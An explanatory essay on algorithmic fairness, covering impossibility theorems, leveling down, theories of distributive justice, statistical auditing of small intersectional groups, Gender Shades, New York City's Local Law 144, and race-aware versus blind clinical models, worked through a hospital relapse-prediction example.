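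The service therefore cannot equalize PPV, false positive rate and true positive rate all at once, and its choice among them can harm one group much more than the other. Suppose it requires a PPV of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% in both groups. By the identity, the true positive rate in group B must fall from 80% to 20%, so the model would miss 400 relapses there instead of 100. In the COMPAS data, the same choice would mean that about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend were rated low-risk. Chouldechova suggests that, at least in some cases, it may be better to give up predictive parity and equalize the error rates.

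Kleinberg and colleagues proved a parallel result for scores. They require calibration within groups and two kinds of balance: patients who relapse must have the same average score in both groups, and so must patients who stay well. Call these averages y and x. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

(1 − p)x + py = p

For group B, with p = 50%, this simplifies to x + y = 1. For group A, with p = 20%, it becomes 4x + y = 1. Both equations hold only when x = 0 and y = 1, so everyone who stays well scores 0 and everyone who relapses scores 1.

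So the three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. With equal base rates, the service could satisfy them by giving every patient the same score, but that would be useless for choosing whom to visit. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if a score nearly meets all three conditions, the base rates must be nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. The theorem also applies to doctors who estimate risk by judgment.

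Demographic parity also conflicts with calibration. It requires both groups to have the same average score, but calibrated scores average 50% in group B and 20% in group A. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) credits Barocas and colleagues with showing that when base rates differ, any two of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration conflict, except in trivial cases.

### What the theorems leave open

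The theorems rule out certain combinations of equalities when base rates differ, so it is a misreading to summarize them as "fairness is impossible", as people sometimes do. They don't rule out fairness for someone who thinks it requires only calibration, or only equalized odds. Kleinberg and colleagues say explicitly that they don't recommend one definition over another.

A group's measured base rate can change. If the gap between groups A and B comes from misfiled check-ups, correcting the records could remove both the gap and the conflict between fairness definitions. If it comes from closed clinics, reopening them might shrink the gap over time.

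The size of the conflict also matters. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, showed that for a yes-or-no outcome and a score that is calibrated over the whole population,

imbalance + miscalibration within groups = MSE × [P(B | relapse) − P(B | no relapse)]

Each term on the left is a weighted sum of gaps between the groups, and MSE is the score's mean squared error. In the example with 1,000 patients per group, group B makes up 71% of those who relapse and 38% of those who stay well, so the total is about 0.33 times the MSE. Halving the MSE halves the total. A change that doesn't affect accuracy can only shift unfairness from one kind to another, which is largely what many fairness methods did in the experiments. However, gaps in opposite directions cancel, so a small total can hide large gaps.

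Other researchers have looked for ways around the conflict. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes a result by Reich and Vijaykumar, who keep the scores calibrated and equalize error rates only in the decisions based on them. The paper also reports that equal error rates and predictive parity can both hold when people change their behavior in response to the rule. This second result may help with rules that people can choose to obey, but not with predicting relapse, which patients don't choose.

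In *Spanning in and Spacing out?*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) replace calibration with a weaker condition, which requires only that a group's base rate lie between its lowest and highest scores. This avoids the theorem but has a considerable drawback. Scores between 10% and 70% would meet the condition for group B even if a score of 30% had no relation to how often the outcome occurred among the people who received it.

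### Alternatives to equality between groups

All the group definitions above require some quantity to be equal. Political philosophers have proposed other ways to distribute a benefit, and *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022) translates several of them into rules for models. If U<sub>g</sub> is the average benefit that group g gets from the decisions, equality requires U<sub>A</sub> = U<sub>B</sub>. Maximin, associated with John Rawls, picks the model with the highest benefit for the worst-off group. Worst-group training applies this rule to a model's errors. Sufficiency requires every U<sub>g</sub> to reach a minimum t. Priority maximizes a weighted total in which gains to a worse-off group count for more.

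These rules can disagree about the same set of models. Suppose the service can choose among three, and measures benefit by the share of relapses each one finds:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 85% | 60% |
| Model 2 | 60% | 60% |
| Model 3 | 70% | 65% |

Strict equality selects Model 2, although Model 1 is better for group A and no worse for group B. Maximin selects Model 3. With a minimum of 60%, sufficiency permits all three, so the service needs a further reason to choose among them. Under priority, the choice depends on the weights. If the service moves from Model 1 to Model 3, group A loses 15 points and group B gains five, so the move is worthwhile only if a point for group B counts more than three times as much as a point for group A.

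According to *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022), maximin allows inequalities that benefit the worst-off group, priority allows those that raise the weighted total, and sufficiency allows any inequality above the minimum. None of these rules specifies how to measure benefit. Counting selections, for example, treats a visit that prevents a relapse the same as one that annoys a healthy patient, although only the first provides much benefit.

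### The leveling-down objection

Model 2 illustrates an old objection to equality. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it must be an improvement in at least one way, even if some people lose and nobody gains. In *Equality and Priority*, Parfit (1997) gives the example of blinding everyone who can see in a world where some people are blind. This would not help the blind, yet anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must find something good in it. Parfit had named the objection in a 1991 lecture, although Temkin, who defends egalitarianism, notes that opponents of egalitarianism had long relied on it.

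The same thing can happen with equalized odds. In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000 patients, suppose the best model the available data can support for group B has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%. Group A's rates are already 80% and 5%. The service can make the groups equal by ignoring the model for a random fifth of group A and selecting 80% of those patients by lottery. Group A's true positive rate stays at 80% and its false positive rate rises to 20%, so equalized odds now holds. On average, 120 more healthy people in group A get visits they don't need, and nobody in group B is better off.

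Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that the field routinely narrows gaps between groups partly by making some people worse off. Developers typically look for the most accurate model that meets an equality constraint. They lose the least accuracy by changing the decisions the model is least sure about, from negative to positive in one group and from positive to negative in the other. In cancer screening, this means telling some people at high risk that they are at low risk. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran examples from two popular fairness toolkits and found that each narrowed gaps by improving one group's rate and lowering the other's. They also cite a study of computer vision in which most fairness methods lowered the average true positive rate in every group.

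They acknowledge that their toolkit results don't establish leveling down by themselves, because one group gained. To test whether the other group had to lose, they replaced the equality constraint with a minimum rate for every group. On a standard dataset of adult incomes, this raised women's selection rate to men's without lowering men's. It usually reduced accuracy more than ordinary methods did at the same level of equality. It would also be harder to do in the follow-up program, where places are limited and an extra visit for one patient may mean one fewer for another. Moving a place from group A to group B is redistribution rather than leveling down, whether or not it is justified.

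Some egalitarians are pluralists, who value equality alongside other things, such as people's welfare. They can reply that blinding the sighted is better in one respect but far worse overall, so nobody should do it. Parfit thinks this misses the point of the objection, which is that leveling down isn't good in any respect. *Egalitarian nonconsequentialism and the levelling down objection* (2018) considers a different version of the objection, on which egalitarians must sometimes recommend reducing inequality when it benefits no one, and argues that the usual pluralist reply to this version also fails.

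Another reply is that unequal treatment is unjust, whether or not an unequal state of affairs is bad. Parfit calls this view deontic egalitarianism and accepts that it avoids the objection. It seems to fit machine learning well, because a model's decisions are things an institution does to people. But this view doesn't show that the lottery in group A is a good idea. The service treated group B worse because it had poor data about them, and needless visits to group A don't correct that.

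The most practical reply is that leveling down can have good effects later. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe how Benton County, Oregon, facing a lawsuit against same-sex marriage, stopped issuing marriage licenses to anyone until the legal question was settled, which put pressure on the state to extend marriage to same-sex couples. A hospital could similarly withhold a model from everyone until it worked acceptably for group B. Jackson, Mississippi, by contrast, closed its public swimming pools rather than desegregate them. The closure deprived everyone of the pools and expressed contempt for Black residents, but the Supreme Court upheld it.

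Leveling down needs a specific defense beyond a smaller gap between groups, such as a credible plan to get something better for the disadvantaged group. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) adds that imposing a rule that may worsen every group's prospects seems unreasonable, especially when the groups refuse it.

### Whose idea of justice?

Kong (2025) argues in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?* that most research on fair machine learning implicitly assumes fairness is about distributing goods equally. Beretta and colleagues argue more broadly that each formal definition of fairness carries ideas of justice and democracy from the culture around it, and they describe five models of democracy. In a competitive democracy, for example, equality means that everyone starts with the same opportunities. An egalitarian democracy tries to reduce the gap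 between rich and poor and deliberately favors people who have less. A fairness definition that suits one of these two models may look unjust to supporters of the other.

Equalized odds compares a model's current error rates for two groups, given their recorded outcomes. It does not account for how either group was treated in the past, or give anyone a claim to extra help because of past wrongs. India's reservations start from the idea that past wrongs do justify extra help.

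Suppose the service has 200 places for 900 patients in group A and 100 in group B. Demographic parity would give group B 20 places. A quota might reserve 50 for them because the region closed the clinics in their districts. Half of group B would then get visits, against 17% of group A. This seriously violates demographic parity, but the quota is intended to produce that difference. Reparation could go further and make the region pay for new clinics, which no choice of threshold can do. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) includes a similar possibility, in which a job agency allocates support programs to historically marginalized groups because they deserve them.

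The argument is persuasive about what the standard formulas leave out, but it is harder to accept that they express a single culture's view of justice. Beretta and colleagues compare concepts without giving evidence about which societies prefer which definition, and they acknowledge that several ideas of democracy can coexist in one society. Western legal systems also differ. Mittelstadt and colleagues report that American courts have repeatedly accepted leveling down as a remedy, while its status in EU law is much more complicated. Quotas are also as easy to express mathematically as equal shares. The cultural assumptions lie mostly in which formulas developers treat as the default.

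### A procedure for choosing

The health service should begin with what the decision means for the people selected. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* works through a calibrated score for two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. At any threshold shared by both groups, the group with the higher base rate has more false positives and fewer false negatives. This places a heavier burden on that group if selection means prison, but if it means a home visit, the model finds more of that group's relapses.

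The next step is to weigh the harm each kind of error does. Under a simple sentencing rule that Chouldechova analyzes, the average sentence gap between Black and white defendants who don't reoffend equals the gap in false positive rates times the difference between the longest and shortest sentences. If the false positive rates differ by 20 percentage points and sentences are either zero or 12 months, the average gap is 2.4 months. In the follow-up program, missed relapses do the most harm, so true positive rates deserve the most attention.

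The service must then decide how far to trust its labels, the recorded outcomes it uses to train and test the model. Equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration are all calculated as if the labels were correct. Chouldechova warns that the COMPAS data miss offenders whom the police never caught, and if the police catch one group more often, the measured error rates are misleading. In the hospital, readmission is a poor label if rural patients die at home instead of coming back.

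| Situation | Definition to start from | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Selection harms people, and the labels are sound | Equal false positive rates | Missed cases may rise sharply in one group |
| Selection helps people, and the labels are sound | A minimum true positive rate in every group | Limited places may force a choice between groups |
| Staff act on the score itself | Calibration within groups | Error rates will differ when base rates do |
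| The labels are wrong for one group | Better labels, with demographic parity as a stopgap | Equal selection can still miss most of the need |
| The gap is real and comes from past injustice | A quota or other priority for the disadvantaged group | Someone must justify its size |

More than one row may apply. The health service should probably count deaths as well as readmissions, and check a sample of records at both hospitals. If the corrected labels look sound, it can require calibration within groups, so that a 20% risk means the same for everyone, and set a minimum true positive rate, such as 70%. If group B falls below that minimum, the service should look for better data or fund more places before it considers making the model worse for group A. If closed clinics explain part of the gap, it can also reserve places for group B. It should tell patients in advance that false positive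 rates will differ, and that group B will probably get more unneeded visits because more of its members are at risk.

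## Measuring fairness in small and overlapping groups

Once the health service has set a minimum true positive rate for every group, it has to check whether the model meets it. Checking one axis at a time can miss serious failures. Suppose the service has 400 patients, 100 in each combination of sex and ethnic group, and the model selects them at these rates:

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
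|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Men | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Both sexes | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A model can satisfy a fairness rule for each of a few groups chosen in advance but badly violate it for combinations of them. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) calls this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to benefit one party. For example, women in group B and men in group A might get visits at a quarter of the rate of everyone else, even though separate audits by sex and by ethnicity find no gap.

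This can happen without anyone intending it. If developers train a model to equalize selection by sex and by ethnicity, it meets both constraints once the totals balance, even if they balance as in the table. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a 2019 follow-up by Kearns and colleagues, in which common fairness algorithms often satisfied constraints on individual attributes but left substantial violations in combined groups.

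### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, the best-known demonstration of combined harm, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that classify a face as male or female. Two existing test collections contained mostly people with lighter skin (about 80% in one and 86% in the other), so they built their own from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person one of six skin types, which the researchers merged into lighter and darker.

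The table gives the reported error rates. The last column is calculated from them by adding the extra error for lighter women and the extra error for darker men to the error rate for lighter men.

| | All faces | Lighter men | Lighter women | Darker men | Darker women | Darker women, if the gaps simply added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 7.7% |
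| Face++ | 10.0% | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 34.5% | 5.9% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 34.7% | 18.8% |

Single-axis audits would also have found gaps, so this isn't a pure case of gerrymandering. IBM's error rate was 20.3% for all women and 22.4% for all darker faces. But those audits would have understated the error rate for darker women, and adding the two gaps would not have predicted it either. The collection had about 270 darker women, so IBM's rate for them is uncertain by only about six percentage points.

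The photographs from the African parliaments tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses, which might have explained the result. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, whose photographs were of comparable quality and included many people of both skin types. Every error Microsoft's program made there was on a darker-skinned woman. They did not conclude that skin color alone was the cause, because darker skin may go along with facial shapes or styles of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

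When auditors repeated the test in August 2018, Microsoft, Face++ and IBM had all released new versions, and their error rates for darker women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst groups had narrowed to 1.5 points at Microsoft and 3.6 at Face++, but was still 16.7 at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered, misclassified 31% and 22.5% of darker women. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker women, while the auditors found 17%, because IBM had counted only predictions made with more than 99% confidence.

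Improvement on this task doesn't guarantee improvement on others. The US standards agency NIST reported in 2019 that most face recognition algorithms match two photographs of the same person more accurately for some demographic groups than for others. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests from face recognition errors in the United States as of March 2026.

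### The cost of finer division

Gender Shades had only four combined groups, with hundreds of faces in each. If the health service crosses two sexes, five ethnicities, four age bands and three income levels, it gets 2 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 120 groups. At the conventional 5% level, a statistical test finds a gap in 5% of the cases where none exists. If the service tests each group, it should therefore expect about six false alarms even if the model treats everyone alike. If the tests were independent, the chance of getting no false alarms would be 0.95<sup>120</sup>, or about 0.2%.

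The service can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence. Under the Bonferroni correction, it would test each group at a level of 5% divided by 120, or about 0.04%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it makes real gaps in small groups very hard to detect. The milder Benjamini–Hochberg correction allows a few false alarms but limits their expected share among the groups that the service flags.

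Neither correction makes the estimates themselves more precise. For a group of n people with a true rate p, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 20 people and a true rate of 30%, the margin of error is 20 percentage points either way, so the measured rate could easily be anywhere from 10% to 50%. Halving the margin takes four times as many people, so a margin of five points takes about 320. With 1,000 test patients, the service would have an average of about eight in each of the 120 groups.

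True positive rates are even harder to measure, because they are calculated only from the patients who relapse. In a group of 20 with a base rate of 30%, that is about six people.

### Size-weighted gaps and differential fairness

Kearns and colleagues deal with small groups by multiplying each group's gap by its share of the population. If m(G) is the selection rate (or another measure of performance) in group G, and m is the rate for everyone, they require

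P(G) × |m(G) − m| ≤ γ

for every group, where γ is the largest weighted gap that the auditor will tolerate. In the example with four combinations, each has a 30-point gap from the overall rate and makes up a quarter of the patients, so its weighted gap is 7.5 points. With γ at five points, the model passes by sex and by ethnicity but fails for all four combinations. The weight stops a group of three people, who can easily show an enormous gap by luck, from dominating the audit.

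An auditor can search for the worst fairness violation without listing every group. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes how Kearns and colleagues turn this search into a learning problem. Roughly, if a rule based on sex, ethnicity and age can predict better than chance who gets selected, then the people who fit the rule form a group that the model treats differently. Finding such a rule can be extremely slow in the worst case, but ordinary machine learning methods often find one in practice.

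Differential fairness, which Foulds and colleagues proposed and Morina and colleagues extended, compares groups by ratio and ignores their size. For every pair of groups G and H, it requires

e<sup>−ε</sup> ≤ m(G)/m(H) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup>

Perfect equality corresponds to ε = 0. In the example, the highest rate is four times the lowest, so the model meets the definition only if ε is at least ln 4, or about 1.39. Keeping every ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 corresponds to an ε of about 0.22. Because every group counts equally regardless of size, chance results in a small group can determine the ε required. If the model happens to select none of the three people in a tiny group, no finite ε is large enough.

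### Whether the size weight lowers the bar

Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) object in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* that the size weight holds models to a lower standard for small groups. If γ is 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population has no protection, since even a gap of 100 percentage points would pass. Disadvantaged groups tend to be underrepresented in data, so the weight may weaken protection for the people that fairness audits are meant to help.

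Minimal justice and consistent conceptualization are two of three proposed requirements for any measure of intersectional fairness. Minimal justice means that the standard must not be lower for some groups than for others, particularly those that have historically faced discrimination. Consistent conceptualization means that a measure must express one idea of fairness throughout. A measure by Molina and Loiseau has been criticized for failing this second requirement, because it is meant to promote equality but allows severe discrimination against a sufficiently small number of people.

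An incentive-compatible measure does not reward developers for collecting less data or for making predictions they know to be wrong. The size weight seems to fail this requirement. Suppose a model is 70 points less accurate for a group than for everyone. If the group makes up 1% of the data, its weighted gap is 0.7 points. If the developer collects more records and raises the group's share to 20%, the weighted gap grows to 14 points, although the model serves the group no worse than before. Demographic parity also fails, because a developer can improve it by deliberately making wrong predictions.

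The weight depends on a group's share of the population, not on the number of people in it. The natural defense of the weight is that nobody can measure a gap reliably in a tiny group, which is true of five patients among 1,000. But in a national system with 10 million patients, the same 0.5% share is 50,000 people, enough to measure almost any gap, so the objection to the weight looks decisive for large systems.

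Himmelreich and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum level of performance, c, for every group and taking the uncertainty into account. For a group with measured performance m and n people, they calculate

m ± 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n)

In their terms, an optimist presumes the model is fair and rejects it only if the upper end of this range is below c for some group. A pessimist presumes the model is unfair and accepts it only if the lower end is above c for every group.

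Suppose that 10 older rural women in group B relapsed, the model found six of them, and the service requires a true positive rate of at least 70%. The range for this rate is about 35% to 85%, so the optimist accepts the model and the pessimist doesn't. Both reject it for group B as a whole, because it found 10 of 50 relapses in the original test, and the range of 11% to 29% is far below the minimum.

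The formula is unreliable when the observed rate is close to 0% or 100%. If the model found all 10 relapses, the margin would be zero, even though 10 patients are too few to show that it never misses one. By an exact calculation, a model with a true rate of 70% would find eight relapses out of eight about 6% of the time, and nine out of nine about 4% of the time. A group therefore needs at least nine relapses before finding all of them is enough to conclude, at the 5% level, that the model's true rate exceeds 70%.

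The choice between pessimist and optimist depends on the stakes. A pessimist might block a useful model because one group is too small to test. An optimist gives developers a reason not to test thoroughly, since more data can only count against the model. Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but in their experiments on standard fairness datasets, the optimist's score generally rose as they added data, because the models improved. This is mildly reassuring, but it wouldn't apply if the extra data were used only for auditing and not for training.

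### Size-adaptive testing

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, return to equality between groups, but they replace the fixed limit on the gap with a statistical test. For each group, the auditor does the following:

1. Count the people selected and not selected in the group, and the people selected and not selected among everyone else.
2. If all four counts are at least 30, use a Wald test. This divides the gap in selection rates by its standard error and gives a 95% interval of the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.
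3. If any count is below 30, use a Bayesian calculation. Add one to each count, which represents a weak starting assumption about the rates. Then draw many sets of rates that are plausible given the counts, calculate the gap in each, and keep the middle 95% of the gaps.
4. Report the gap, its interval and the strength of the evidence. If the interval excludes zero, report a violation.

The model selected 178 of the 1,000 patients in the original test. Suppose the 1,000 patients included 20 older rural women in group B, and the model selected one of these women (5%) and 177 of the other 980 patients (18%). The gap would be 13 points.

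A Wald test would give an interval of about −23 to −3 points and report a violation. But the model selected only one of the women, so the procedure uses the Bayesian calculation, which gives an interval of about −17 to +6 points and no violation. The Bayesian result is more sensible, because if the women's true chance of selection were 18%, like everyone else's, the model would still select one or none of them about 10% of the time.

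The same procedure works for true positive rates if the auditor counts only patients who relapse, though the counts then shrink.

Some groups are too small for any result to count as evidence. When the model rejects 30% of everyone, the test reports a violation in a group of 10 only if at least six members are rejected. When the model rejects half of everyone, at least nine must be rejected. When it rejects 90%, the group needs at least 35 members, even if the model rejects all of them. This is because 35 people who each have a 90% chance of rejection will all be rejected about 2.5% of the time (0.9<sup>35</sup>), which is roughly the threshold for a two-sided 5% test. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) calls the range below this limit a "no-power zone".

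The follow-up program selects about 18% of patients, so by the same reasoning, a group with nobody selected would need about 19 patients. Nearly all of the 120 groups would be too small, as they average eight patients each.

Ferrara and colleagues compared their test with a fixed limit of 10 points on two standard datasets, one on income and one on reoffending. They split the data at random 20 times. For one small group in the reoffending data, the fixed limit showed a violation in about half of the splits, while their test gave the same result every time. For a large group in the income data, their test detected a gap of under 10 points.

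The test's consistency doesn't show that it is accurate, because nobody knows which groups in these datasets a model treats unfairly. A test that never reported a violation would also be perfectly consistent. Ferrara and colleagues' test checks whether a gap exists, whatever its size, so with enough data it will report a gap of half a point. Someone still has to choose the 5% significance level and decide how large a gap matters, although they say their method removes the arbitrary threshold.

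### The significant-excess score and SAFER

A verdict of "violation" or "no violation" doesn't distinguish a small gap from a large one. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) introduces a score called significant excess, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval. If a group's gap is 30 points and its interval runs from 15 to 45, its significant excess is 15 points. If the interval includes zero, as it does for the 20 older rural women, the score is zero. Averaging the scores over all groups gives one number for the model.

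The paper also presents SAFER, a training method based on the same idea. An ordinary fairness penalty pushes a model to shrink every gap in its training data, including gaps that are only noise. SAFER mostly penalizes the part of a gap that exceeds what chance could explain. At each training step, it

- replaces yes-or-no decisions with a smooth approximation, so that small changes to the model have a measurable effect on the gap;
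- calculates the strength of the evidence for each group's gap, and from that a threshold;
- penalizes the gap above the threshold, while holding the threshold fixed so that the model can't lower the penalty by making the estimate noisier;
- adds a small penalty that applies to all gaps, because otherwise training stalls when gaps get close to the threshold.

On each of five datasets, the researchers compared the most accurate version of each method that at least halved the average significant excess in true positive rates. They measured accuracy by log loss, which is lower when predicted probabilities fit the outcomes better. SAFER had the lowest log loss on all five. Its lead over the next best method was clear on the income data (0.383 against 0.411) but negligible on a German credit dataset (0.535 against 0.536).

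The German data had almost no statistically significant gaps, and SAFER's log loss stayed near 0.53 even with a strong fairness penalty. Without the threshold, the penalty also applied to gaps that were just noise, and log loss rose to about 0.69, which is what a model gets by giving everyone a risk of 50%.

These comparisons somewhat favor SAFER because they judge fairness by the score it was built to reduce. That score isn't corrected for testing many groups either, so some of the excess it counts will be due to chance. The more serious problem, which the paper acknowledges, is that a real gap in a small group can stay below the threshold, and SAFER then does little to reduce it. For the older rural women, this could mean that nothing changes until the data includes more of them.

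### Borrowing strength from similar groups

Size-adaptive testing estimates each group's rate separately. Partial pooling instead combines a small group's own data with data from similar groups. A simple version is

estimate = (n × the group's own rate + k × the average rate in similar groups) ÷ (n + k)

Here n is the number of people in the group, and k is larger when similar groups vary little. Suppose the model finds 6 of 20 relapses (30%) in one group and averages 60% in similar groups. If k is 20, the estimate is 45%, and the margin of error falls from about 20 points to 15. The larger n is, the more the estimate depends on the group's own data.

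Pooling can hide the distinct harm that intersectional audits are meant to find. In Gender Shades, the separate gaps for sex and skin type suggested an error rate of 5.9% for darker women at Face++, but the actual rate was 34.5%. If an auditor pooled the two figures and gave the suggested rate the weight of 20 people (k = 20), the estimate for the roughly 270 darker women in the collection would be 32.5%, close to the actual rate. With only ten women and the same error rate, the pooled estimate would be about 15%, which is steadier than the unpooled rate but less than half of it.

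Partial pooling is therefore most useful for deciding which groups to investigate next. The service should publish the raw counts beside the pooled estimates, so that readers can see how much each estimate depends on data from people outside the group.

### A test on American health records

Souligne and Subbian (2026), in *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue*, applied an intersectional audit to published models that predict bleeding in people taking common antidepressants and stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat. They rebuilt the models using data from All of Us, an American research program that deliberately recruits people whom medical research has underrepresented.

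For the stroke model, the gap in true positive rates was 1.8 points by race and 3.2 points by gender, but 9.4 points between groups defined by both. Some of this increase is expected. The rate for all women is an average of the rates for Black women and white women, so it must lie between them. The gap between the highest and lowest combined groups therefore can't be smaller than the gap by race or gender alone, and noise tends to make it larger.

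Souligne and Subbian also estimated the gaps that would appear if group membership were random, which are a better comparison. Most of the observed gaps were about that size. For the stroke model, the unfairness they could attribute to group membership was close to zero. The results for the bleeding models were less clear. Average unfairness in these models' negative predictions was between 0.14 and 0.32, above the researchers' tolerance of 0.10, but the groups' uncertainty ranges overlapped substantially.

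Souligne and Subbian suggest that the gaps probably reflect other differences between patients, such as their illnesses and medications. Chance could explain the gaps just as well. Only 667 of the 12,850 people in the antidepressant study had a bleed. The study included 183 Asian patients, so at the average rate about 10 of them would have bled, with fewer in each sex. With so few cases, even a large failure by a model could look like random variation. The study is a good reason not to claim discrimination whenever a combined gap exceeds a single-axis gap, but it is weak evidence that the models treat every group equally well.

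### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City requires one kind of intersectional measurement. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers employers that use certain automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions. An independent auditor must have checked the tool for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city that it uses the tool.

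The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each category:

impact ratio = selection rate of the category ÷ selection rate of the most selected category

If the tool produces scores, the auditor uses the share of people in each category who score above the median. The categories are sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of them, such as Hispanic women. If a hiring tool selected people at the rates in the four-way example, its impact ratios would be 1.0 by sex and 1.0 by ethnicity, but 0.25 for two of the combinations, so the audit would reveal the gerrymandering.

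The law doesn't set a minimum ratio for a tool. Many people compare the results with the four-fifths rule, an American guideline under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination, but a low ratio doesn't by itself require the employer to stop using the tool. The required categories also leave out age and disability.

Impact ratios don't account for uncertainty, which is a particular problem when the category with the highest selection rate is small. If a tool happens to select six out of 10 people in one category, that 60% becomes the benchmark for everyone else. Auditors may omit categories below a 2% limit, which, like the size weight, is based on a category's share instead of its number of people. Among 100,000 applicants, they could omit a category of nearly 2,000 people, which would be easy to assess.

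Published audits have been rare. In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. A missing report is hard to interpret, as the title suggests, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. The employer may have broken the law, concluded that it was exempt, or used no such tool.

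Enforcement has been weak as well. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city agency responsible for the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. State auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

### Why a result that is not significant does not show fairness

A test can find no gap because there isn't one or because there are too few people to detect it. Suppose a model finds 80% of relapses among most patients but only 50% among older rural women in group B, and 10 of these women relapse. A two-sided test at the 5% level detects a gap only if the model finds four or fewer of the 10 relapses. That happens 38% of the time, so the audit would usually miss the 30-point gap.

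If the service treated every such result as a pass, it could make almost any model look fair by testing fewer people or dividing them into smaller groups. To support a claim of fairness, it has to show that any gap is small. It should decide in advance how large a gap it could tolerate, say 10 points, and claim that the model treats a group about equally only if the whole interval lies within 10 points of zero. An interval from −17 to +6 includes zero but extends past −10, so the service doesn't know whether the model meets that standard.

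The hospital can then look for better evidence. It could combine several years of records, if neither the model nor the patients have changed much, or collect more records from the groups it knows least about. It could also ask nurses to review individual cases. If the model missed four of the 10 relapses among older rural women, nurses could read those four files in an afternoon and might find that all four women had their earlier care at a clinic whose records never reached the hospital.

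## Deciding whether the model should use group membership

An audit requires data on which group each patient belongs to, but a model can make predictions without it. The health service could use ethnicity only for its audits, or it could also let the model use ethnicity to predict relapse.

### Blind and aware models

A blind model doesn't use ethnicity, so it gives two patients the same score if the rest of their records match. The argument for it is that similar cases should be treated similarly. Patients also can't change their ethnicity, and using it as an input makes it easier to present a prejudice as a finding.

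The argument for an aware model is that patients with the same record may have different risks depending on their group. Suppose 500 patients in group A and 50 in group B have no earlier illnesses on record. Nearly all the group A patients really were healthy, and 5% relapse. Many of the group B patients had illnesses that no doctor wrote down, and 40% relapse. That makes 45 relapses among 550 patients, so a model that uses only the record gives everyone a risk of about 8%. With a threshold of 20%, it selects nobody and misses 20 relapses in group B. An aware model would put the risk at 40% for the group B patients and select all 50.

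Someone who opposes using group membership could reply that the service should complete the records, or give the model a feature that describes the problem directly, such as how long each patient has been in the records. If that feature works, ethnicity adds nothing. The choice is harder when no such feature exists and better records are years away.

Each side also worries that the other makes social causes look innate. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, warn that race in a clinical model can act as a "smoke screen" that attributes unequal health to an immutable trait. Wang and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that people who ignore past discrimination more easily attribute present gaps to innate differences. Either can happen, depending on what the group label stands for in the model.

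### Why deleting an attribute does not remove it

A model that isn't given ethnicity can often reconstruct it from other features, as the loan model did with postal codes. Group B makes up 10% of the patients, so the odds that a random patient belongs to it are 1 to 9. Suppose living in a certain district is six times as common in group B as in group A, needing an interpreter is five times as common, and using a certain clinic is three times as common. If these features are independent within each group, the odds that a patient with all three belongs to group B are 6 × 5 × 3 ÷ 9 = 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. If group B relapses more often, training will tend to give weight to all three features, with much the same result as if the model had calculated this probability and used it.

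Traces of group membership can be hard to see. Suriyakumar and colleagues cite research that found proxies for race in clinical notes after redaction and in medical images after heavy filtering. Deleting every feature related to ethnicity isn't a good solution either, because some, such as needing an interpreter, matter in their own right.

Deleting group membership also doesn't fix a badly chosen target, such as the spending that understated rural patients' needs. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* describes a 2019 study of an algorithm that selected patients for a care management program by their past use of health care. Black patients had faced more barriers to care, so they were less likely to be selected even when they were sicker.

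### The race term in kidney equations

Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. The result, the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), is lower when the kidneys work less well. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, older equations raised eGFR by about 16% for Black patients, based on the conjecture that Black Americans had higher average creatinine because they had more muscle.

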